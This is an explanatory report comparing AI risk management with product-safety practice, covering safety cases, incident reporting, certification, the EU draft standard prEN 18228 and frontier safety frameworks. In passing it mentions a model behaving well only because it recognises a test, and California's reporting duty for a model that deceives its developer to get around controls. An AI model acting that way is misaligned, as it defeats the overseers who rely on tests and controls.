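Testing alone cannot support the strongest claims, so engineers combine it with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The method became established in Britain's nuclear and chemical industries. It spread to offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for every installation, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992.

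The author starts with a top-level claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For the X-ray software, the main claim could be that it leads to no more than 2 serious harms in 100,000 scans of adults, in hospitals that follow the one-hour rule. Part of the argument might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses no more than 4% of collapsed lungs | A test on 1,000 X-rays with known diagnoses | Other hospitals may have different scanners and patients |
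| The alert reaches a radiologist who can respond | Timed trials, including night shifts | The trials may not cover a network failure |
| Radiologists notice a collapsed lung in an image marked as routine | None yet | Hurried staff may trust the ranking |
| Few patients who wait less than an hour suffer serious harm | Doctors' estimates | Nobody has followed real patients |

The empty entry in the third row is the most useful part. The previous risk estimate depended on radiologists noticing these cases, and the safety case makes it obvious that the company has no evidence that they do. A list of completed procedures could hide that gap. Safety cases also suit new technology, because a regulator can judge the argument before anyone has enough experience to write detailed rules.

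Kapusta and colleagues build their whole process on this idea, which they call an "assurance case". Their top-level claim covers usefulness as well as safety, and the system counts as assured only once the relevant people have accepted the argument. In TR 5469, ISO and IEC also suggest using an assurance case to connect a model's test results to a limit such as ALARP. Some frontier AI developers have also begun to write safety cases.

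UL 4600 is a standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL. Its central requirement is a safety case, which must be independently assessed. The standard contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must address each item or explain why it does not apply. It does not prescribe a particular technology, design or number of test miles.

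The best-known criticism of safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias, because engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, made this objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and recommended that engineers try to show how the system could be unsafe.

A British military accident supports the criticism. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had been drawn up between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger, but that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" and treated the work as paperwork.

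The Nimrod safety case failed badly, though a checklist completed by the same people might have failed too. A practical remedy is to have someone outside the team look for facts that would defeat each claim, and to record any that remain unanswered. For the X-ray software, that person might spend a few nights on a ward and count how often radiologists respond to the alert. For a general-purpose model, the reviewer would have to ask whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the test, and might currently have no reliable way to find out.

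## Governance, monitoring and remedy

Suppose six months after the X-ray software's release, a hospital tells its sales contact that the 45-minute alert keeps reaching a radiologist who has gone home. Improving the model would not solve this. The salesperson has to pass the complaint on, someone at the company needs the authority to change the alert, and someone has to find out what happened to the patients who waited.

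### Responsibilities inside the organisation

The OECD describes its Govern step in a single sentence, but NIST divides its Govern function into 19 subcategories. Under the NIST subcategories, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. The organisation lists its AI systems, records who does what, trains staff and partners, and plans how to retire a system safely. It also needs a way for outside feedback, such as the hospital's complaint, to reach the developers regularly. But the organisation decides how much risk management it needs based on its own risk tolerance, so one that tolerates more risk may do less.

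Guide 51 has almost nothing on governance, monitoring and remedy, but ISO 14971 has a good deal. It requires top management to provide resources and competent staff, set a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and review the risk management process at planned intervals.

| Subject | Guide 51 | ISO 14971 | OECD and NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management responsibility | None | Resources, competent staff, risk policy, planned reviews | Similar; the OECD adds staff incentives and whistleblower procedures |
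| Documentation | Part of validation | A traceable file for each device | Policies, lists of systems, records of risks and impacts |
| Culture | None | No requirement | Critical thinking and a "safety-first mindset" |
| Affected people | Manufacturers predict their behaviour | Manufacturers collect information from users | Organisations consult them |
| After release | Review of the tolerable level as technology improves | Collect information, review it and act | Monitoring, feedback and appeals |
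| Business partners | None | Information from the supply chain | Checks on suppliers; the OECD adds customers |
| Remedy for victims | None | None | Appeals (NIST); compensation and other forms (OECD) |

Product-safety standards cover culture, consultation, business partners and remedy less fully. They cover management responsibility no less fully, at least for medical devices, and are stricter on documentation. An inspector can use a medical device's file to trace each hazard to its assessment, its control measure and the evidence that the measure works.

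Culture is much harder to inspect, since any company can write "safety first" in a policy. One reason to include it anyway is that the Nimrod safety case was based on the assumption that the aircraft was already safe.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring after release is one of the closest matches between AI frameworks and established safety standards. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers, after releasing a product, to collect information from production, users, the supply chain and public sources, and to check whether it reveals a new hazard or makes a known risk unacceptable. The OECD asks companies to check almost the same thing, whether "previously undetected risks exist or previously assessed risks are no longer acceptable".

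Neither text explains how the X-ray company could notice a gradual change. Suppose hospitals that supply a tenth of the scans install a new scanner, and the retrained software's miss rate on their images doubles from 3% to 6%. These hospitals see 100 collapsed lungs a year, so the company should expect six misses there instead of three. Across all hospitals, the total rises from 30 to 33, which nobody would notice. Even at the affected hospitals, the old rate would produce six or more misses by chance in about one year in twelve.

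The company would learn more quickly from something it can measure on every scan, such as whether the image was marked urgent. The affected hospitals would then supply 10,000 data points a year. A change in the share of images marked urgent would give the company a reason to test images from the new scanner, though it would not prove that the software was missing more collapsed lungs.

To count misses, the company needs the patients' final diagnoses, which the hospitals hold. ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to collect information but gives it no power to make hospitals share it. The company would have to put data sharing into its contracts. The OECD's guidance covers this kind of arrangement with customers.

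### Reporting incidents and recalling products

In many countries, the law also requires manufacturers to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. Similar duties now exist for some AI developers.

| Rules | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU medical device law | Manufacturer | Incidents that led, or might have led, to death or serious harm to health | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious harm; 2 for a serious public health threat |
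| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Provider | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
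| OECD common reporting framework | Anyone | Incidents and hazards | None |

The reporting deadlines for medical devices and high-risk AI are nearly the same, but the triggers differ. Suppose a software fault attaches an X-ray's priority ranking to the wrong patient, and a patient with a collapsed lung drops to the bottom of the list. A nurse notices the patient struggling to breathe, and the patient recovers without harm. Device law requires the company to report the fault because it might have led to a death. Under the AI Act's definition, the fault would not be a serious incident, because nobody was harmed. For medical devices, the Act requires makers to report only infringements of fundamental rights and leaves other reporting to device law. California's law covers one kind of event without injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially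 higher risk of catastrophe.

The OECD's framework is instead meant to make incident reports from different countries comparable. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) started with 88 possible criteria from four sources, including the OECD's portal on product recalls. It kept 10 that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 others, for a total of 29.

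Only seven of the 29 items are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection with the incident, information about the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The name of the system, its developer, the date and the country are optional. Somebody could therefore submit a complete report that a radiology program had injured a patient without naming the program or the country. A regulator could not use that report to order a recall, although researchers could still count it.

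Requiring few criteria is sensible because a patient may not know which program ranked the X-ray, and a form that required the name would exclude that patient. Perset and colleagues also let national authorities make more of the criteria mandatory. For example, a regulator could require manufacturers to give the product's name and version but leave those fields optional for the public.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies seven dimensions of a reporting system, including who submits and receives reports, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can remain anonymous and what happens after a report is submitted. The OECD's framework mostly specifies what a report contains and leaves these other matters to each country. It gives no guidance on corrective action, and its field for measures already taken is optional. EU device law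 requires manufacturers to investigate serious incidents and take any corrective action needed.

Anonymity could matter a great deal for reporting near misses, which often only an employee knows about. The OECD's form has fields for the reporter's role, affiliation and email address. In American aviation, pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before adding the reports to its database. An AI company's engineers might be more willing to report a near miss to a similar body than to a regulator that could fine their employer.

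A manufacturer may have to recall a product after an incident. The AI Act similarly requires providers to correct, withdraw, disable or recall high-risk systems that do not comply with it. The OECD advises companies to stop development and deployment when severe harm is occurring. It also recommends a "high bar" for bringing back a model that has proved capable of causing harm, with extensive testing that ideally involves outsiders.

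The X-ray company could disable a faulty version at every hospital within hours, much faster than a manufacturer could collect thousands of shredders. But a developer cannot recall copies of a model it has published for download, so the checks before release have to catch the faults that a recall would otherwise address.

### Duties to business partners and affected people

In 2024, governments revised the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, to emphasise responsible business conduct and cooperation with suppliers and users. The OECD's 2026 due diligence guidance turns this into advice for three groups of enterprises:

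- **Group 1** supplies what developers need, such as data, labelling, computing power, chips or money. These companies should find out which of their customers build AI and what kinds. They should then ask the riskier ones what harms they have identified and what they are doing about them.
- **Group 2** designs, builds, tests, supplies or operates AI systems. These companies should keep a register of their systems, assess and reduce the risks, and look closely at risky sales before approving them. The OECD also suggests rewarding sales staff for following the policy.
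- **Group 3** uses AI in its own work. These organisations should list all their uses of AI and decide which need a closer look. Where feasible, they should run their own tests on AI that they build into products and services.

In the X-ray example, a firm that labels images belongs to Group 1, the company to Group 2 and the hospital to Group 3. A business can belong to more than one group. The hospital would be a "deployer" under the EU AI Act, but the OECD uses "deploying" to mean making a system available to others, which is a Group 2 activity.

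Medical device makers also check their suppliers, under the quality management standard ISO 13485, because a bad component could injure a patient. The OECD is also concerned with the supplier's own conduct. If a company finds a problem, the OECD suggests agreeing on a corrective plan with deadlines and, if the company has too little influence alone, working with other buyers within competition law. It also advises concentrating on "control points", the few large firms, such as chip makers, that many others depend on. This saves work, but if every buyer relies on the same check of one large developer, they will all miss the same problems.

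The guidance gives one set of figures on the effect of such pressure. Starting in 2022, a coalition of investors approached 44 companies, from a group of 150 technology companies, that had not published principles for AI. The campaign helped persuade 14 more companies to publish them, bringing the total to 47 of the 150. Publishing principles is a modest result, and the figures do not show whether any of these companies caused less harm afterwards.

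The OECD also gives workers and other affected people a larger role. Under ISO 14971, the X-ray company might study how the one-hour rule affects radiologists. The OECD would have the hospital discuss the rule with the radiologists before introducing it, and respond to what they said. They might point out that one person cannot meet the limit at night, a problem the company would otherwise discover only after release. The OECD accepts that an organisation with hundreds of AI systems cannot consult people about each one and may do so more generally, but then the radiologists might not be asked about the one-hour rule.

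ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to tell users about significant residual risks, usually in the documents that come with the device. The OECD wants companies to inform the public as well, including about significant risks, how they set priorities, and attempts to get round safeguards. But under a note to the guidance, companies need not disclose information that could harm their competitive position unless investors need it. A miss rate worse than a rival's would be such information, and patients have at least as much interest in it as investors do. The OECD does separately advise companies that have caused or contributed to a harm to give affected people all the information relevant to them.

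### Remedy for people who are harmed

The OECD expects a company that has caused or contributed to harm to help restore the victims, where possible, to the position they would have been in without the harm. It lists five forms of remedy: restitution, compensation, rehabilitation, satisfaction (such as an apology) and guarantees that the harm will not happen again. If a company's AI system missed a collapsed lung and the patient was left disabled, the company might pay damages and medical costs, apologise and withdraw the faulty version.

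The OECD observes that other AI frameworks cover remedy less fully than its own guidance. Civil society groups seem to agree, since OECD Watch's *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI* credits the guidance with covering "aspects missed in many parallel laws and standards". Still, NIST's framework includes processes for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal a system's decisions, and the AI Act lets people complain to the authorities.

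Product law, rather than product-safety standards, covers compensation. Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, the maker of a recalled consumer product must normally offer owners a choice of at least two remedies from repair, replacement and refund. Victims of a defective product can also sue for injuries and damage to property. The EU's new liability rules, which apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly include software.

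These laws would not help the 400 older applicants whom the retailer's hiring program unfairly rejected each year. The applicants might have a claim under discrimination law, if they learned of the unfair rejections. Under the OECD's guidance, the retailer would act without waiting for a lawsuit, for instance by having recruiters review the rejected applications.

The OECD's approach is weak on enforcement. Anyone can complain about a multinational company to a National Contact Point, an office that governments set up to promote the OECD's guidelines. It offers mediation, publishes a final statement and may make recommendations, but it cannot order the company to pay. Product liability law covers fewer kinds of harm, but a court can enforce it.

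### What ISO/IEC 42001 certification shows

A hospital choosing X-ray software may see that one supplier has a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. An outside body issued it after auditing the supplier's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews. The auditors interviewed staff and examined a sample of records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year.

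The certificate is evidence that the supplier has a working system for managing AI and follows it in the areas the auditors sampled, but it does not show how many collapsed lungs the software misses. In its crosswalk, NIST matches its subcategory on demonstrating that a system is safe with ISO/IEC 42001 provisions on risk assessment, verification and validation, monitoring and event logs. Auditors can confirm that the supplier does these things, but the standard sets no limit on how much harm the software may cause. One supplier could accept 2 serious harms in 100,000 scans and another 20, and both could be certified.

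A certificate also covers only a stated scope, which may be one office or product line. The supplier can leave out some of the standard's suggested controls if it justifies the decision. The hospital should therefore check that the certificate covers the team that makes the X-ray software, and ask which controls the supplier left out.

Audits can fail badly, as the PIP breast implant scandal shows. PIP, a French manufacturer, filled implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel, although the German certification body TÜV Rheinland had assessed its quality system. TÜV Rheinland's inspectors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and did not test the implants or examine the business records that might have exposed the fraud.

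Even so, certification has advantages. A test result applies to one version of a model, and a supplier may release a new version every month. The management system covers every version, and an auditor who returns each year can check whether the supplier tested each one before releasing it. An auditor could also trace the hospital's complaint about the alert from the salesperson to the engineers and find out where it was delayed, which no test of the model would reveal. Certification also helps small hospitals, which cannot inspect every supplier themselves.

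The criticism is therefore strongest when a certificate replaces evidence about the product. Medical device regulators avoid this by assessing both the manufacturer's quality system and, for riskier devices, the technical evidence for the device. European standards bodies are writing a separate quality management standard for the AI Act, partly because ISO/IEC 42001 focuses on the organisation's own objectives.

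After the PIP scandal, the EU also required certification bodies to make unannounced visits to device makers and test samples of their products. Auditors of AI management systems could likewise arrive without notice and run their own X-rays, with known diagnoses, through the version of the system that hospitals are using that day.

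## The European draft standard for AI risk management

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system is legally a product, like a lift or an infusion pump. European standards bodies are therefore drafting a risk management standard, prEN 18228, modelled on product-safety standards. It applies the process of Guide 51 and ISO 14971 to all high-risk AI, including systems that can violate people's rights without injuring anyone.

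### Why the Act needs a product standard

Evas counts 26 EU laws in the same legal framework as the AI Act, including those on machinery, medical devices and toys. In this framework, legislators write the essential requirements in general terms and leave the technical detail to standards. Manufacturers show that their products conform and attach the CE mark, and authorities can inspect products on sale. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. The citation gives products that follow the standard a presumption of conformity.

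That presumption makes sense only if the standard concerns the product. The retailer's hiring program, for example, shortlists 20% of qualified applicants over 50 and 30% of equally qualified younger ones. An inspector has to find out how the program affects applicants, and would learn little about that from a well-run process for protecting the retailer's profits.

### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 of the Act sets out the risk management duties of a provider, the organisation that develops an AI system and sells it or uses it under its own name. The retailer is a provider because it built the program for its own use.

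The retailer must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For hiring software, a known risk is bias against older applicants, and a foreseeable one is that busy recruiters never look beyond the first 20 names. The retailer then estimates and evaluates these risks for the program's intended purpose and for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and adds any that emerge once the program is in use. It must also consider whether the program is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

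The order of measures is the same as in Guide 51, except that the last step can include training for deployers, the organisations that use the system. The provider must first reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Unlike the British ALARP test, this wording makes no exception for cost. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information, so a provider could still argue about what is reasonable. After taking these measures, the provider must judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall.

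Article 9 gives testing a larger role than Guide 51 does. Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has already defined. For example, the retailer could require that the shortlisting rates of equally qualified older and younger applicants differ by no more than 2 percentage points. If it chose the threshold after seeing the ten-point gap, it could set the limit at 12 points and the system would pass.

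Providers also have to test the system, both to choose their measures and to confirm that it performs consistently. If the retailer removed graduation dates from a sample of applications and the gap shrank, it would know that the program had been inferring age from those dates, and could redesign the program to stop this.

### Why the existing AI standards were not enough

In the 2024 presentation with Evas, Soler Garrido of the Commission's Joint Research Centre examined whether ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 could serve as standards for these duties. Besides the mismatch in the definition of risk, he found that the two documents focused more on organisations than on products, offered guidance where the Act needs requirements, and had gaps in their technical coverage of the Act.

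The lack of requirements matters to an inspector because a retailer that briefly considers the effects on applicants and changes nothing has not breached a standard that only recommends considering them. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, but they apply to the management system. Soler Garrido concluded that a harmonised standard should concern AI systems and products, apply across sectors, address the risks named in the Act and contain clear, sufficiently prescriptive requirements.

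The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC gave the work to their joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The committee declined to develop the risk management standard with ISO and IEC because of the particular European context, according to a newsletter from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2024).

Because of that decision, companies that sell worldwide may have to follow ISO/IEC 23894 for some customers and the European standard for others. The OECD's project on common terms was meant to prevent such duplication, but a joint text would have had to reconcile two different definitions of risk.

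### The draft compared with ISO 14971

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May draft of prEN 18228, is based on "established principles of product-safety-focused risk management", according to its introduction. Its scope excludes risks faced by organisations, so the analysis covers the harm to the 400 older applicants who miss an interview but not the retailer's expected legal costs of €150,000 a year.

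The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. The sentence is almost word for word the one in ISO 14971, with "providers" in place of "manufacturers". Much of the structure also comes from the medical standard:

| Subject | prEN 18228 | ISO 14971 | Main difference in the draft's headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management, staff, plan and file | 4.1–4.3, 4.5, 4.6 | 4.1–4.5 | A separate provision on the policy for setting risk criteria |
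| Acceptability criteria | 4.4 | Within 4.2 and 4.4 | A clause of their own, with separate processes for residual risk and overall residual risk |
| Life cycle | 5 | No separate clause | New |
| Risk analysis | 6 | 5 | "Risk scenarios" alongside hazards and hazardous situations |
| Risk evaluation | 7 | 6 | None |
| Testing | 8 | No separate clause | New, with provisions on test plans, real-world tests, monitoring and reports |
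| Risk control | 9 | 7 | The order of measures has its own provision; two ISO 14971 headings are missing |
| Overall residual risk | 10 | 8 | None |
| Risk management review | 11 | 9 | None |
| Collecting and acting on information | 12 | 10 | "Pre-market and post-market" in place of "production and post-production" |

The draft standard follows the same sequence as the risk management standard for medical devices, from risk analysis to evaluation, control, overall residual risk and review. The last clause of both standards covers collecting information, reviewing it and acting on it.

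The draft's clause on acceptability criteria is longer than anything ISO 14971 has on the subject. The extra length is sensible because a device maker can often draw on clinical practice and the standards for similar devices, whereas the retailer has no established figure for a tolerable gap between age groups. An annex covers the evidence for such criteria.

The testing clause comes between risk evaluation and risk control, while Guide 51 puts validation at the end. This order matches the Act's use of tests to select measures. The draft still provides for verifying those measures under risk control. It defines real-world testing as temporary testing in the intended context of use, outside a laboratory or simulation, and notes that people may have to give informed consent. Consent could be awkward for the retailer, because an applicant who wants the job may not feel free to refuse.

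The two missing headings are "benefit-risk analysis" and "risks arising from risk control measures", though the draft may still cover these subjects elsewhere. There is a good reason to leave out the first. ISO 14971's exception for medical benefit would be much harder to defend for a hiring program, because the program's benefits go mostly to the employer.

The draft covers ISO 31000 in a one-page informative annex, which adds no requirements. The draft's scope also excludes managing an organisation's own risks. A company with an ISO 31000 process would therefore still need to carry out the product analysis.

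### Definitions taken from Guide 51 and changed

iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry that reproduces part of the draft, includes notes on where the definitions come from. Those of risk, hazardous situation and residual risk come from Guide 51 unchanged. The definition of a hazard is also the same, with added notes that a cyber threat can be a hazard or cause one. The definition of acceptable risk matches Guide 51's definition of tolerable risk.

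The committee added interference with fundamental rights to the definition of harm and removed damage to property and the environment, which now counts only when it can lead to injury or to interference with rights. If an AI system that controls a warehouse's sprinklers floods the building at night and ruins the stock without putting anyone at risk, the damage is harm under Guide 51 but may not be under the draft.

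This fits poorly with the draft's definition of a serious incident, which is copied from the Act and includes "serious harm to property or the environment". The provider could thus have to report the warehouse flood without having had to analyse the risk beforehand. The committee could solve this by restoring the words it removed from Guide 51.

The draft standard treats reasonably foreseeable misuse more broadly than Guide 51 does. Such misuse can be intentional or result from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The retailer would have to consider applicants who use a chatbot to fill their applications with words that its program scores highly. If younger applicants do this more often, the age gap could widen even though the program has not changed.

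The draft also defines vulnerable groups to include everyone under 18 and people who depend on an AI system's decisions for their livelihood, and it notes that vulnerability can be temporary, such as after a job loss. Many of the retailer's applicants would fall within this definition. Representatives such as advocacy groups or independent experts can speak for affected people. The draft defines consultation as seeking views before making a decision, and a note recommends it for setting risk criteria, where the retailer has the least information to rely on.

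### Whether rights fit probability and severity

The general dispute over whether rights violations count as harm takes a specific form in the draft, which defines an interference as an impairment of the protection a right provides, even without loss or suffering. Reading another person's private data without consent is an interference even if it has no further consequences, and so is covert surveillance that the person never discovers.

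With this definition, probability is often uninformative. Suppose a border agency scans the faces of a million travellers a year. If each scan interferes with privacy, the probability of harm is 100% from the first day, and improving accuracy does not lower it. The agency can still reduce the severity, for example by deleting each image within seconds, but it cannot decide whether the system is acceptable by estimating how often something goes wrong.

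The draft distinguishes absolute rights from qualified rights, and each kind causes a different problem for the calculation. An absolute right allows no limitation, so the only acceptable rate of interference would be zero, which no test can demonstrate. A qualified right allows interference under certain legal conditions, usually that it serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. Deciding whether those conditions are met requires judging the reasons for the interference, so a court might accept a large difference between age groups if the demands of a job explain it, and reject a small one that has no explanation.

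Some of these difficulties have practical answers. For absolute rights, the provider can treat the limit as a design rule and leave out any function that would infringe them, much as a toy maker avoids toxic paint without first estimating how many children would swallow it. For qualified rights, the provider can record separately whether an interference is legally justified and, if so, how to make it smaller and rarer. According to a note in the draft, the provider does not have to express severity as a number.

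Annex C covers fundamental rights in about five pages. One part covers how protection varies between rights, and another covers how to set acceptability criteria for interferences with them. Like the annex on ISO 31000, it is informative, so an inspector could not fault a provider merely for ignoring it. That is a weakness, because providers most need firm requirements when setting criteria for rights.

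The draft also distinguishes rights that private organisations have a particular legal responsibility to protect from those that only states must protect. Age discrimination law binds the retailer directly. Other rights might matter when the police use a program but not when a shop does, so a provider that sells to both would need separate analyses.

This leaves engineers and managers to predict what a court would decide. EU data protection law already requires many companies to assess risks to people's rights before they process sensitive data, so the task is not new. But it needs input from lawyers and affected people, and a provider that gave Annex C to the team that wrote the FMEA would probably assess those risks badly.

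The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported on 27 November 2026 that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had called for more openness in how these standards are developed. Committees can rely largely on engineering knowledge when they write standards for lift cables, but writing criteria for interference with rights involves choices that the public has more reason to want to see.

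### Failures that depend on where a system is used

Another objection is that a provider analyses its system before release, while many failures depend on where and how a deployer uses it. Suppose a software company sells a hiring program to 200 employers, and the program favours applicants who live nearby. In most towns this does no particular harm. In one town, nearly all members of an ethnic minority live on the outskirts, and the program shortlists 10% of them instead of the usual 30%.

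The company could hardly have found this before release without studying the geography of all 200 towns. Its overall figures would not show the problem either. If each employer receives 100 applications a year from qualified members of minorities, the average shortlisting rate is 29.9%, almost the same as it would be without the town.

The draft partly addresses this problem in several ways. The intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use, so the company could restrict the program to settings it has tested. It could also run real-world tests in different kinds of towns. After release, the company has to collect and review information from use, and it would see the 10% figure if it looked at the rate for each employer instead of the average.

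Monitoring comes after the first applicants have lost their interviews, and it depends on data that the employers hold. The Act requires some deployers, mainly public bodies, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, so people who know the town do part of the analysis. A private employer generally has no such duty for a hiring program. The objection is right about what a provider can foresee, but it supports adding checks by deployers. The provider's analysis would still catch problems that occur everywhere, such as a preference for recent graduates.

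### The state of the draft and the dates of the rules

In May 2023, the Commission asked for the AI Act standards by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a later one of August 2025. The German standards institute DIN attributed the delay to continuing difficulty reaching consensus.

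The risk management draft went out on 7 May 2026 for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. Finland took comments until 9 July, according to SFS's *prEN 18228* (2026). Germany published the draft in German and English and took comments until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced a result by early December. iTeh Standards gives 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date.

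The enquiry vote may be the last one on the draft. According to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*, CEN and CENELEC have allowed drafts for the Act to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote. This saves months but leaves fewer chances to correct problems such as the draft's omission of property damage.

Only the quality management standard, EN 18286 (drafted as prEN 18286), is finished. It covers the written policies, design checks, record-keeping and responsibilities that Article 17 of the Act requires of a provider. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission then cited it in the Official Journal, with effect from 14 October. An annex in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) shows how the draft corresponds to ISO/IEC 42001, so companies certified to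 that standard can see which of their documents they might reuse. Following EN 18286 gives no presumption that a provider has met Article 9.

The delays changed the law. In November 2025, the Commission proposed making the start of the high-risk rules depend on the availability of standards and other support, as ETUC (2025) reported. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead in the Digital Omnibus on AI, published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

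The retailer will have little time even if the standard appears on schedule. The quality management standard took about two and a half months from announcement to legal effect. If the risk management standard took as long, it would have legal effect in mid-June 2027, less than six months before the retailer has to comply. The draft also relies on an unfinished companion standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. If either standard is late, the retailer must show compliance with Article 9 by other means.

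### Medical devices and machinery

Many high-risk systems are already subject to product-safety law. EU lawmakers have treated medical devices and machinery differently:

| Example | Main rules | Date for the AI requirements | Risk management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring program | AI Act | 2 December 2027 | Article 9; prEN 18228 once it is final and cited |
| X-ray software | Medical device law and the AI Act | 2 August 2028 | ISO 14971, with the Article 9 duties added |
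| Forklift with AI emergency braking | Machinery Regulation | The Commission must add them by 2 August 2028 | ISO 12100; standards for the AI Act are optional |

Article 9 lets the X-ray company combine its AI Act duties with the risk management process it already runs under medical device law. It can keep one file and add what the Act requires but ISO 14971 does not, mainly the analysis of fundamental rights.

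That addition can change the result. Suppose the retrained software misses 30 of 1,000 collapsed lungs, as expected, 18 among the 400 women and 12 among the 600 men. The software still marks 97% as urgent, which meets the company's requirement. With the one-hour rule, the women whose collapsed lungs were missed would suffer about 0.36 serious harms a year. If half of the 100,000 scans are of women, that is 0.72 per 100,000 scans of women, well below the limit of 2. Everything is acceptable in the analysis of health risks, but the software misses 4.5% of collapsed lungs in women and 2% in men. The company now has to ask whether this difference is discrimination and whether more training images of women would reduce it.

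Medical device makers have long objected to doing the same work under two laws. Under the Omnibus, the Commission can limit particular AI Act requirements where sector law already gives equivalent protection. Mondaq, writing about the provisional deal in May, called this only a partial compromise for medical devices compared with the solution for machinery.

Machinery makers no longer have to follow the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI directly. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies occupational risks, explains that the Commission must write those requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. A forklift maker should then need only one conformity assessment for the whole vehicle. Until machinery standards cover AI, the maker may use the AI Act's harmonised standards for the requirements those standards address.

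Trade unionists fear a gap in protection during the transition. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake does not engage. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that manufacturers may use the AI Act standards during the transition, but that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee.

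The gap is narrower than the forklift example suggests. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and its essential safety requirements cover machines with AI. It requires some autonomous control systems to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year. A maker that follows ISO 12100 also has to treat a pedestrian in the forklift's path as a hazardous situation, whatever technology controls the brake. The maker does not yet have a binding set of AI-specific duties, such as checking whether the training data included people who are crouching or carrying boxes.

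The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which affects every product in this group. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for user assistance or convenience do not qualify. An emergency brake has a safety purpose, but a maker might describe a camera that highlights pedestrians on the driver's screen as an assistance feature. Drivers could still come to rely on it. Under Guide 51, the maker would have to predict that reliance and address it, and the authorities could ask for evidence of this before accepting the maker's description.

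## Frontier developers' safety frameworks compared with the standards

The European draft standard suits an AI system with a purpose that its provider can specify. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models cannot specify one, so they start from the disasters they want to prevent and test whether a model could help cause one. They describe this process in their frontier safety frameworks.

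At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, many developers promised to publish a safety framework. Twelve had done so by late 2025, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Six others that made the promise had not.

### How a framework works

Most frameworks contain the same steps:

1. The developer lists a few severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or people losing control of a model.
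2. For each risk, it sets one or more capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do to make the disaster more likely.
3. It tests new models for those abilities.
4. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer must apply stronger safeguards before it releases the model or, in some cases, before it continues development.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' frameworks also commonly include a timetable for the tests and a commitment to halt development if the safeguards are not ready.

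OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

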